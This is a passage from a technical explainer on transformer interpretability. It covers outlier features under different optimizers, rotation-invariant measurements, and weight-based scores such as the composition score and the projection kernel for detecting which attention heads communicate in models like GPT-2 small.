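He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, confirmed that simpler forms of normalization don't prevent outliers. Removing normalization altogether, with other changes to keep training stable, did reduce them. In models with 7 billion parameters, it brought kurtosis down from over 600 to under 10. (Their version of kurtosis uses each coordinate's typical size over many tokens and has a minimum of 1, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.)

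An identity from their paper helps to explain how normalization can matter without favouring any axis. Let $X$ hold the stream vectors of $n$ positions as rows, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^{\top}\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right side consists of dot products between positions, so rotation doesn't change it. It is large when the vectors at different positions are similar. The left side splits this total between outlier coordinates and correlations among coordinates, and rotation can change the split. For example, if every position held the same vector, kurtosis could range from 1, if the vector were spread evenly over all axes, to $d$, if it lay along a single axis.

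In He and colleagues' experiments, the layers with the most similar vectors also tended to have the highest kurtosis. So the architecture can affect the total, while the optimizer affects how much of it ends up on single coordinates. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) makes this argument about Adam and a newer optimizer, SOAP, though for image-compression networks.

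SOAP applies Adam's rule in coordinates that follow the main directions of the gradients themselves. If the weights rotate, these coordinates rotate with them. He and colleagues compared the two optimizers at the same learning rate in language models with 125 million parameters:

| Architecture | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| With gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
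| Without standard normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam. SOAP also slightly improved the predictions of all three models.

### Muon and the current evidence

Muon, another recent optimizer, takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient, $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and uses $UV^{\top}$ as its step. Rotating the gradient to $QU\Sigma V^{\top}$ changes the step to $QUV^{\top}$, so Muon has no preferred axes for the matrices it trains. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) show in *ARO* that simplified versions of SOAP and Muon both apply an Adam-like rule in rotated coordinates. They suggest that such optimizers may train models faster partly because they exploit the rotational symmetry of the residual stream.

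In practice, engineers usually leave the embeddings to Adam, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes. Park and colleagues measured how much this matters in models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for everything | 361 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus extra matrices next to the embedding and unembedding | 703 |
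| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus a single gain | 67 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 |

The last version still had no outliers after a trillion tokens. The comparison doesn't include Adam with the same two changes, so it can't show how much of the final result is due to Muon.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and measured the ratio of each vector's largest coordinate to its median. Muon gave the lowest ratio. Shampoo gave the highest, which seems to conflict with the SOAP results, since SOAP takes its rotated coordinates from Shampoo. The difference may arise because they measured activations near the model's output, where He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers. Their architecture was also different. Even so, working in rotated coordinates doesn't guarantee small outliers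 everywhere.

Muon is now used to train large models. A variant was used to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or outperformed AdamW in models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Outlier coordinates in older models may therefore be a poor guide to those in newer ones.

It isn't clear that these coordinates represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect they are a by-product of the optimizer, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. Guda (2026) points out in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that researchers have so far described them only by their unusual statistics, not by function.

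### Which measurements survive a rotation

A measure of overlap between components should have the same value for two versions of a model that differ only by a rotation. Many common measures don't meet this requirement.

| Unchanged by a rotation | Changed by a rotation |
|---|---|
| Virtual weights | The value of one coordinate |
| Lengths of vectors and angles between them | The number of coordinates two components share |
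| Angles between read and write subspaces | The largest entries in a row of weights |
| Singular values and effective rank | Kurtosis |

Normalization makes the angles meaningful. Without it, we could double the first coordinate of every writer and halve it in every reader. In the four-number stream, reader B's virtual weight from $w$ would still be 1, but the cosine of the angle between B and $w$ would fall from 0.32 to 0.22. RMSNorm rules out such stretching, so angles are well defined once the gains are folded into the readers. In a model without normalization, like the modified GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues, the permitted changes of coordinates preserve virtual weights but can change angles.

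Outliers can still distort a measure that rotation doesn't change. A rotation spreads a large coordinate over many entries, but that coordinate's contribution to the vector keeps its length and still lies along one direction. Suppose the vectors at two unrelated tokens share an entry of 20, and their other 1,279 entries are randomly 1 or −1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.24 in any rotated coordinate system, almost entirely because of the shared outlier. Researchers therefore sometimes repeat a comparison after deleting the outlier coordinates.

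A direction can also be special without being an axis. Guda measures the stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token the model predicts. If the stream is rotated, this direction rotates with it. It was at 84 to 87 degrees to the directions in which activations varied most between prompts. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the angle alone isn't strong evidence of special structure.

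Comparisons between separately trained models also have to allow for rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70M that started from different random weights. A set of features learned from one copy's activations was useless for reconstructing another's. After a single rotation to align the two streams, the features accounted for 85–99% of the variation. Agreement about when individual features were active improved much less, from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44. A rotation can therefore align most of the geometry of two models without making their features interchangeable.

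## Can weights show which heads communicate?

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair has three matrices of virtual weights, one for each kind of composition, and each matrix has 589,824 entries. That is too many to read, so researchers reduce each matrix to a single score and look for pairs whose scores stand out. The most common score detects some known connections and misses others, largely because it averages over all the directions the two heads use.

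### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced this score in 2021. It uses the Frobenius norm, $\|M\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a writer with output matrix $W$ and a later reader with input matrix $R$, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

For two heads, $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and $R$ depends on where its output enters the later head.

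| Kind of composition | Reader matrix $R$ |
|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK}$ |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^{\top}$ |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}$ |

The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if the reader responds to none of the directions the writer writes in. Doubling all the weights of either head or rotating the stream leaves the score unchanged. Changing the arbitrary coordinates inside a head also has no effect, because the formula contains only the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Wang, who calls $C$ the coupling coefficient, applies the same formula to neurons and embeddings. For two neurons, it reduces to the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction.

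The K-composition score uses $W_{QK}$ rather than $W_K$ alone, even though $W_K$ computes the keys from the residual stream. This is because a head can have key directions that its queries never match, and these have no effect on where it attends. Such directions have a gain near zero in $W_{QK}$, so they add almost nothing to the score, whereas a score based on $W_K$ alone would count them in full.

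### An average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition shows what $C$ measures. Write the reader as $R = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ and the writer as $W = \sum_\ell s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^{\top}$, so that the reader's input directions are $v_k$ and the writer's output directions are $a_\ell$. Their product is

$$RW = \sum_{k,\ell} \sigma_k s_\ell \,(v_k^{\top} a_\ell)\; u_k b_\ell^{\top}.$$

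The dot product $v_k^{\top} a_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_{k\ell}$ between two unit vectors. The matrices $u_k b_\ell^{\top}$ each have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another, so the squared norm of the sum is the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$\|RW\|_F^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} \big(\sigma_k\, s_\ell \cos\theta_{k\ell}\big)^2 .$$

In the same way, $\|R\|_F^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ and $\|W\|_F^2 = \sum_\ell s_\ell^2$. Dividing gives

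$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \quad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

Here $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the reader's total squared gain, and $q_\ell$ is direction $\ell$'s share of the writer's. Each set of shares sums to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines.

To find the chance level of $C^2$, suppose we rotate the writer's directions at random relative to the reader's. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the $d$ axes of the stream sum to one, and a random rotation favours no axis, so each squared cosine is $1/d$ on average. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages $1/d$, whatever the gains. In GPT-2 small, the chance level is therefore 1/768, or about 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of 0.036.

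The gains matter a lot for non-random pairs. For example, a reader with gains 3 and 1 and a writer with gains 2 and 1 might both use the same plane.

| The reader's gain of 3 meets | Gains of the product | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| the writer's gain of 2 | 6 and 1 | (36 + 1) / (10 × 5) = 0.74 |
| the writer's gain of 1 | 3 and 2 | (9 + 4) / (10 × 5) = 0.26 |

The two subspaces are identical in both rows, yet the second pair would look almost unrelated in the four-number stream, where the chance level is 0.25. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that two components use different parts of the stream. The lower score is still defensible, because this reader responds weakly to the writer's strongest output.

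Most heads also cannot get high scores. $C$ can equal 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. If two heads each have 64 equal gains and use the same 64 dimensions, $C^2$ is only 1/64, or 0.0156. If a reader and a writer both treat all 768 directions equally, their score is exactly the chance level. Wang considers this the right result because the pair shows no selective alignment.

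### A bug in the first diagram

Elhage and colleagues first used the score on a two-layer model without MLPs. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes and drew lines between heads whose scores remained above zero. The diagram showed one previous-token head feeding the keys of several induction heads, and no other notable composition.

The diagram was wrong. In a later correction, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, traced the error to a software library for multiplying low-rank matrices quickly. Some properties of a product survive when the order of the factors changes. The trace of $AB$, for example, always equals the trace of $BA$. The library used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid:

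$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0.

For K-composition, the library should have computed the norm of $W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O W_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the earlier one, but it sometimes moved $W_Q^{\top}$ to the end. The result then also depended on $W_V W_Q^{\top}$, which is large when the later head's queries and the earlier head's values read the same directions. Induction requires this match, because an induction head compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has copied. The library had therefore accidentally computed something close to an induction detector, which filtered out most other composition.

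The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere in the model. The score therefore separates connected heads from unconnected ones less cleanly than it appeared to in the original diagram.

More recently, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found a similar result in the K-composition scores of another two-layer model. Two previous-token heads should have had high scores as inputs to the model's strongest induction head. Only one of them did, and many other pairs of heads had moderately high scores.

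### Why one shared direction is hard to see

The problem is worse in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues computed scores for heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads. Merullo and colleagues credit *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) with noticing the same noise in larger models, although Singh and colleagues trained only two-layer networks.

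Those small networks do suggest that a single pair might not stand out because many pairs share the work, so no single connection has to be strong. The networks learned to match images of handwritten characters with labels, and each developed several induction heads. In the network that Singh and colleagues examined most closely, three previous-token heads supplied the induction heads with input. Any one of the three was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to be more accurate than guessing.

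The averaging in $C^2$ is another reason. Suppose we keep only one of the writer's singular components, $s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^{\top}$. Its gain cancels, and its score is

$$C_\ell^2 = \sum_k p_k \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

The score of the whole head is then

$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2 ,$$

an average of its component scores, weighted by the writer's gains. A component that matches the reader perfectly will barely affect this average if its own gain is modest.

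For example, if two heads have 64 equal gains each and share exactly one direction, that direction contributes 1/64², or 0.00024, to $C^2$, compared with a chance level of 0.0013. If we score the shared component alone, $C_\ell^2$ is 1/64, or 0.0156, which is twelve times the chance level.

A contribution of 0.00024 from one shared direction is easily lost in the variation among trained heads. It would be noticeable if all the other heads were random, because by Wang's formula for the variance, the $C^2$ of randomly oriented heads with equal gains would typically differ from the chance level by only about 0.00003. But trained heads are not randomly oriented, and in Wang's census of all pairs, most pairs are much further from chance than that, some above it and some below.

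### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored the singular components of each head separately. They label each component by adding a third number to the head's label, counting from zero in order from largest gain to smallest, so 8.6.2 is the component of head 8.6 with the third-largest gain.

In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), inhibition head 8.6 feeds the queries of name-mover head 9.9. Of head 8.6's 64 components, 8.6.2 had by far the highest score with head 9.9, five standard deviations above the average of the others. This is unlikely to be luck, since the highest of 64 random draws from a normal distribution would typically be a little over two standard deviations above average. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component.

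They also found a clear signal in V-composition. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds inhibition head 7.9 mainly through two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which both matched component 7.9.6. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well, as one would expect if they carry information about duplicates. (The researchers also edited these channels, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them.)

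None of these components has the largest gain in its head, and 7.9.6 ranks seventh, so selecting components by gain would have missed them. They also contribute relatively little to the whole head's score.

The same method recovered part of the IOI circuit from weights. Merullo and colleagues started from component 7.9.6 and looked for earlier heads that write into it and later heads that read from it. Heads from the known circuit stood out more clearly than they did with whole-matrix scores. They describe this as finding the signal for almost the full circuit without running the model. However, they judged by eye how well the heads stood out, and they knew to start from 7.9.6 only because earlier researchers had run the model.

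Finding connections that nobody has described is a harder test of the scores. In one case, the scores led to a plausible connection, but its purpose remained unclear. Among the components that scored highly with head 9.9's queries, Merullo and colleagues found four from heads outside the IOI circuit: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. They investigated head 8.3, which had the strongest connection. It failed a token-copying test that head 9.9 always passes, and removing component 8.3.0 had almost no effect on inhibition in the IOI task. But head 8.3 attended more to nouns that suit the current verb, such as "pork" after "eating" rather than after "drinking". When the researchers added its write direction to the stream, head 9.9's attention to the expected words rose slightly on average, but the effect varied between examples.

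### Where single components fail

Component scores did not help identify the connection between heads in induction. Merullo and colleagues compared the components of previous-token head 4.11 with the keys of induction head 5.5, and no component stood out, even though K-composition between such heads is the best-known case of composition.

The likely reason is the amount of information the heads have to pass. An inhibition head mostly signals which of two positions to avoid, and one direction is enough for that. A previous-token head has to send the induction head the identity of the preceding token, out of about 50,000 possibilities. If that information is spread over dozens of directions, no single component will dominate, but the average over all of them may well be high. Consistent with this, Wang finds that head 4.11 has the highest whole-matrix K-composition score with every induction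 head in GPT-2 small.

Component scores suit narrow channels and whole-matrix scores suit broad ones, so a search that uses only one type of score will tend to miss the other kind of channel.

Both versions have trouble with rotary models because the product for Q- and K-composition changes with the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. V-composition doesn't have this problem. In Pythia-160m, they found that induction head 4.11 composes strongly with a single component of inhibition head 6.6 through head 6.6's values.

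### Comparing subspaces without their gains

Another approach uses principal angles, which compare only the subspaces and ignore how strongly a component reads or writes each direction. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors orthogonal to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines of these angles.

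Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, used principal angles in a small transformer with one layer and a stream of 128 numbers. It learns to add numbers modulo 97, and it shows grokking, which means that it begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. They compared 11-dimensional subspaces of its weight matrices:

| Subspaces compared | Mean cosine |
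|---|---|
| What attention writes and what the MLP reads | 0.923 |
| What the MLP writes and what the unembedding reads | 0.885 |
| What the MLP reads and what it writes | 0.330 |

Two random 11-dimensional subspaces of this stream would have a mean cosine below 0.3. The subspaces that components write to therefore closely match the ones the intended components read from, while the MLP writes in mostly different directions from those it reads. This alignment wasn't specific to grokking. It is also less surprising here than in a large model, because in a one-layer model only the MLP and the unembedding read what attention writes.

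The comparison depends on first reducing each matrix to its few strongest directions. This MLP has 512 neurons, enough to read all 128 dimensions of the stream, and the principal angles between two subspaces that each fill the stream are all zero. Mehendale and Chopra had reason to choose a number near 11, because between 8 and 13 of the strongest directions per matrix were enough to keep the trained model's outputs within 10% of their original values, but the cutoff is harder to justify in most models.

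Attention heads don't need a cutoff, because their weight matrices already have low rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues combine the 64 principal angles between two heads into one number, the projection kernel:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

If two subspaces share five directions exactly and are otherwise orthogonal, PK is 5. For two random heads in GPT-2 small, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. If we set all the gains of both heads equal, PK is $64^2$ times $C^2$, where $C$ is the composition score.

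For Q-composition, PK compares the columns of the earlier head's $W_O$ with the rows of the later head's $W_Q$, without using $W_V$ or $W_K$. This helps in rotary models, where the rotation leaves the read subspaces unchanged, so PK is the same at every distance. In models with grouped-query attention, however, all the heads in a group share one key subspace and one value subspace, so PK can't distinguish between them as later heads in K- or V-composition.

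The difference between the measures is clearest in the earlier example, where two components use the same plane but distribute their gains differently.

| Measure | Strong meets strong | Strong meets weak | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C^2$ | 0.74 | 0.26 | which directions account for the score |
| $C_\ell^2$ of the writer's stronger component | 0.90 | 0.10 | the writer's other directions, and all its gains |
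| Principal angles | 0° and 0° | 0° and 0° | all gains |
| PK | 2 | 2 | all gains, and how the overlap is divided |

A PK of 2 could come from two shared directions or from eight pairs of directions at 60 degrees. All of these measures also ignore sign because they depend on squares, so an earlier head that draws a later head's attention towards certain tokens can have the same score as one that pushes it away from them.

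### Does leaving out the gains help?

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that gains make the composition score misleading, because a few strong directions can dominate it. They also found that the score changes substantially when researchers simplify a model's weights before analysing them, for example by folding in normalization.

One of their objections also applies to PK. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the reader and the writer leaves their product unchanged but usually changes the composition score. Stretching the stream in this way also changes angles, and therefore PK. In models with normalization, folding the learned gains into the readers resolves this ambiguity for both measures.

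To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with roles from the IOI circuit, adding some previous-token and induction heads that the original circuit left out. They ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure and scored how well the top-ranked pairs picked out labelled heads, using the area under the precision–recall curve. The maximum score is 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of heads with labels.

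| Measure | Q | K | V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

On this test, the composition score is no better than random for queries and values. It does better for keys, as expected if induction uses a broad channel. PK is clearly better for queries and keys but only slightly better than random for values. Two general measures of matrix similarity reached 0.409 and 0.428 for values. PK also averaged higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

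The test is generous because a measure can score well by finding labeled heads, whether or not they are known to communicate with each other. Some of PK's highest scores match documented links, such as those from inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6 and from previous-token heads to induction heads. Others are for links between late heads with similar roles, such as 10.0 and 11.2, which also count as successes. Some links in the published circuit were missing even from the 30 highest scores for each kind of composition.

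PK and the composition score rank pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. The selection itself causes part of this drop, since a pair can enter the group by scoring highly on just one measure. Still, researchers usually investigate only the top pairs, and they would choose different ones depending on which measure they used.

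A high PK score needs further investigation, as head 4.7 shows. Its values read directions in which many earlier heads write, and it writes in directions that many later heads read, so it had high scores with both groups and looked like a hub. Yamagiwa and colleagues then found that the head attends almost entirely to its own position, so it mostly reads the stream and writes back to it at that position. Later heads could have read the earlier outputs directly, and the researchers say it remains unclear what the head adds.

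Overlap between subspaces is more than an accident of training, though. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the distribution of PK with the one expected from random subspaces. The difference was large when they paired one head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights, but small when they paired an earlier head's value weights with a later head's output weights, a pairing that can't carry information between the heads.

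### Which directions does real text use?

These measures count a direction even if real text never produces any variation along it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a similarity measure that takes the data into account. They compared heads in the same layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters to see whether the heads' OV matrices read from, or write to, the same directions.

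Their measure is a weighted form of Frobenius cosine similarity. Without the weighting, for two readers $R_1$ and $R_2$, it is

$$\frac{\text{tr}(G_1 G_2)}{\|G_1\|_F\,\|G_2\|_F}, \qquad G_i = R_i^{\top} R_i .$$

Two identical heads score 1, no matter how many directions they use. $C^2$ would have the same numerator for these matrices, but its denominator would be $\text{tr}(G_1)\,\text{tr}(G_2)$, so two identical heads with 64 equal gains would score 1/64.

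In the model's second layer, the directions that different heads read overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or less. Heads that attend to the previous token also wrote to different subspaces. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore take different information from the same token position instead of duplicating each other's work.

A group of previous-token heads can divide the stream among themselves even if heads with the same role tend to have overlapping weights, as Yamagiwa and colleagues found. In GPT-2 small, a pair with the same role had a higher PK than a pair without a shared role about 81% of the time. But same-role pairs are rare, and most pairs with very high overlap did not share a role. The two studies also used different models, and Yamagiwa and colleagues compared heads across layers as well as within them.

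If several heads each carry part of a signal, no score for a single pair of heads will capture all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues instead decompose each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. Unlike singular components, the pieces don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. In the attention layers, a typical piece spans several heads.

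## What appears when every writer and reader in a model is compared?

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all the head pairs in GPT-2 small but left out its MLPs. Wang scored every writer against every later reader, including neurons, in seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Most pairs of heads were far from randomly oriented. In GPT-2 small, one group of heads identified from the weights contains most of what the model needs to copy repeated text. Wang's other main result, that two directions of the stream are critical to this ability, is much less certain.

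The scores describe potential connections. A high score means the weights would let a signal through, but Wang stresses that it doesn't show whether any signal passes when the model processes a particular text.

### Scoring 134 billion pairs

The map has 18 classes of connection. Twelve of them run from earlier heads, neurons, the token embedding or the position matrix to a head's queries, keys or values. The other six are heads to neurons, heads to the unembedding, neurons to later neurons, neurons to the unembedding, the token embedding to neurons, and the position matrix to neurons. Pythia has no position matrix, so it lacks four of these classes.

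GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs to score and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. Two neurons need only a dot product, but two heads seem to need the product of two 768 × 768 matrices. Wang avoids this by rearranging the squared norm. For K-composition, let $X = W_K W_O$ combine the later head's key matrix with the earlier head's output matrix. Then

$$\|W_{QK}W_{OV}\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big(X^{\top}\,(W_Q W_Q^{\top})\,X\,(W_V W_V^{\top})\big),$$

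and every factor on the right is only 64 × 64. (Unlike the faulty shortcut behind the 2021 diagram, this rearrangement is valid.) The full map takes 15 seconds to compute for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

### How far head pairs are from chance

For each pair of heads, Wang asks how unusual the squared composition score $C^2$ would be if one head's directions were rotated at random. The chance level is $1/d$ for every pair, but the spread around it depends on the gains. With $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ as the shares of squared gain in the reader and the writer,

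$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[C^2]}}, \qquad \text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \tfrac1d\Big).$$

The variance is larger when a few directions hold most of the gain, since one lucky alignment then matters more. In models with random initial weights, 2–3% of head pairs have a $z$ above 2 and about 2% have one below −2. The trained models look very different:

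| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

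Averaged over the three kinds of composition, between 70% and 89% of each model's head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance. Wang calls those above chance super-coupled and those below it avoidant. V-composition is the only kind with more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones, and this holds in all seven models. This fits the 2021 finding that V-composition was rare in small attention-only models, but nobody has explained the pattern.

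The $z$-scores are large mainly because the chance distribution is narrow. Heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small, which Wang uses as an example, have a $z$ of 15.7. If the directions they use were completely orthogonal, $C^2$ would be zero and $z$ would be −36, so the chance level is 36 standard deviations above zero. A $z$ of 15.7 therefore means that $C^2$ is only about 44% above chance. On the same scale, the median $z$ for avoidant V-composition pairs in this model is −10, which puts $C^2$ about 28% below chance, so these heads still overlap.

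Random orientation is also a weak baseline for trained weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that overlaps between value weights and output weights looked the most random of any pairing, but their spread still differed noticeably from that of random subspaces. They advise caution with significance tests against such a baseline. Some of the departure from chance in the table may therefore be unrelated to communication.

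Grouping the scores by layer gives a rough picture of GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position matrix more than chance, while almost all others read it less. Heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to write where heads one to three layers later read. Wang concludes that layer 0 "writes for the end of the network", because its heads have below-chance overlap with the heads of layers 1 to 7 but strong overlap with those of layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding.

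The overlap with the unembedding has another possible explanation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, so a head that writes in the directions of input tokens also scores highly with the unembedding. Neurons are ambiguous for the same reason. Those in later layers overlap more with the embedding, but they could be reading either the original token or the prediction the model is forming.

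### Pairs of neurons

For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of a cosine. Its exact distribution under random orientation is known, so Wang could calculate how many of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs should score above any given threshold by chance.

| Cosine above | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
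| 0.50 | effectively zero | 2,066 |

Chance can't explain these numbers, but only about one pair in 300,000 exceeds 0.5, and most of the distribution looks random. The count also varies between models. GPT-Neo-125M has as many neuron pairs as GPT-2 small, but only 376 exceed 0.5.

On ordinary text, the activations of these strongly aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. One would expect this if the earlier neuron drives or suppresses the later one, but it could also happen because both neurons respond to the same thing in the stream. Wang didn't remove any of these connections to test which explanation is right, and says that the neuron-level part of the map remains largely untested.

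### When the structure appears

Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved during training, which let Wang repeat the comparison at different stages. The results for Pythia-160m, which trained for 143,000 steps, were:

| Training step | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
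| 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| 143,000 | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |

Above-chance overlap is widespread after less than 1% of training, and most below-chance overlap develops later. Wang dates the start of avoidance to between steps 1,000 and 4,000. That fits the keys and queries, but 7% of V-composition pairs were already below chance at step 1,000, more than the 2% expected. The change was slower in Pythia-2.8B, where no V-composition pairs were below chance at step 1,000, 9% were at step 4,000, and half were by the end.

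### Picking out exceptional pairs

Random rotation is a poor standard for deciding which connections to draw. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs have a $z$ of at least 2, so a diagram of them would contain nearly half of all possible links. To find the exceptional ones, Wang compares trained pairs with each other. The 28,512 candidates (9,504 pairs of heads, each with three kinds of composition) go into 33 groups according to the kind of composition and the number of layers between the heads. Within each group, a pair's new score is

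$$z_e = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would let the exceptional pairs hide themselves, because a few very high scores inflate the standard deviation. When Wang tried this, the estimated spread grew by up to a factor of five and 61% of the links disappeared.

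A standard correction for multiple testing then keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%, which leaves 1,051 links. A false discovery is a pair whose score is ordinary for its group, so the 5% doesn't limit how many links go unused when the model runs. The method also assumes that real channels are rare within each group. If most pairs in a group communicated strongly, their scores would set the median and few of them would stand out.

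### Long links and communities

The connected part of GPT-2 small's graph contains 133 of the 144 heads and has 717 links, counting each linked pair of heads once. The median link spans five layers, while the median for all possible pairs is four. About 6% of pairs in adjacent layers have a link, compared with 11–14% of pairs seven or more layers apart.

Each pair is compared only with others at the same distance, so this result means that more of the distant pairs stand out from their group, not that distant heads have higher scores in general. The choice of measure may also matter. Yamagiwa and colleagues observed that the composition score often favours widely separated heads, such as those in layers 1 and 11, more than their own measure does.

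Wang next used an algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of heads with more links inside the group than one would expect from each head's total number of links. The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. The division changed only moderately with different random seeds.

The usual measure of such a division is modularity, the share of links inside groups minus the share expected at random. Wang's division scores 0.283. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, give 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range for networks with strong communities. Random networks can also score high. According to *Comparing community structure identification*, one with 128 nodes and 1,024 links can reach 0.208, and sparser random networks, such as one with 717 links, tend to score higher.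 *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) therefore recommends comparing a network's score with the best score for a random network of the same size. Wang doesn't report that comparison, so modularity alone is weak evidence for these communities.

One community of 30 heads provides better evidence. It includes all five heads that Wang identified as the strongest induction heads by running the model, and two of the three name movers from the indirect object identification circuit. The algorithm grouped these heads together in all ten runs.

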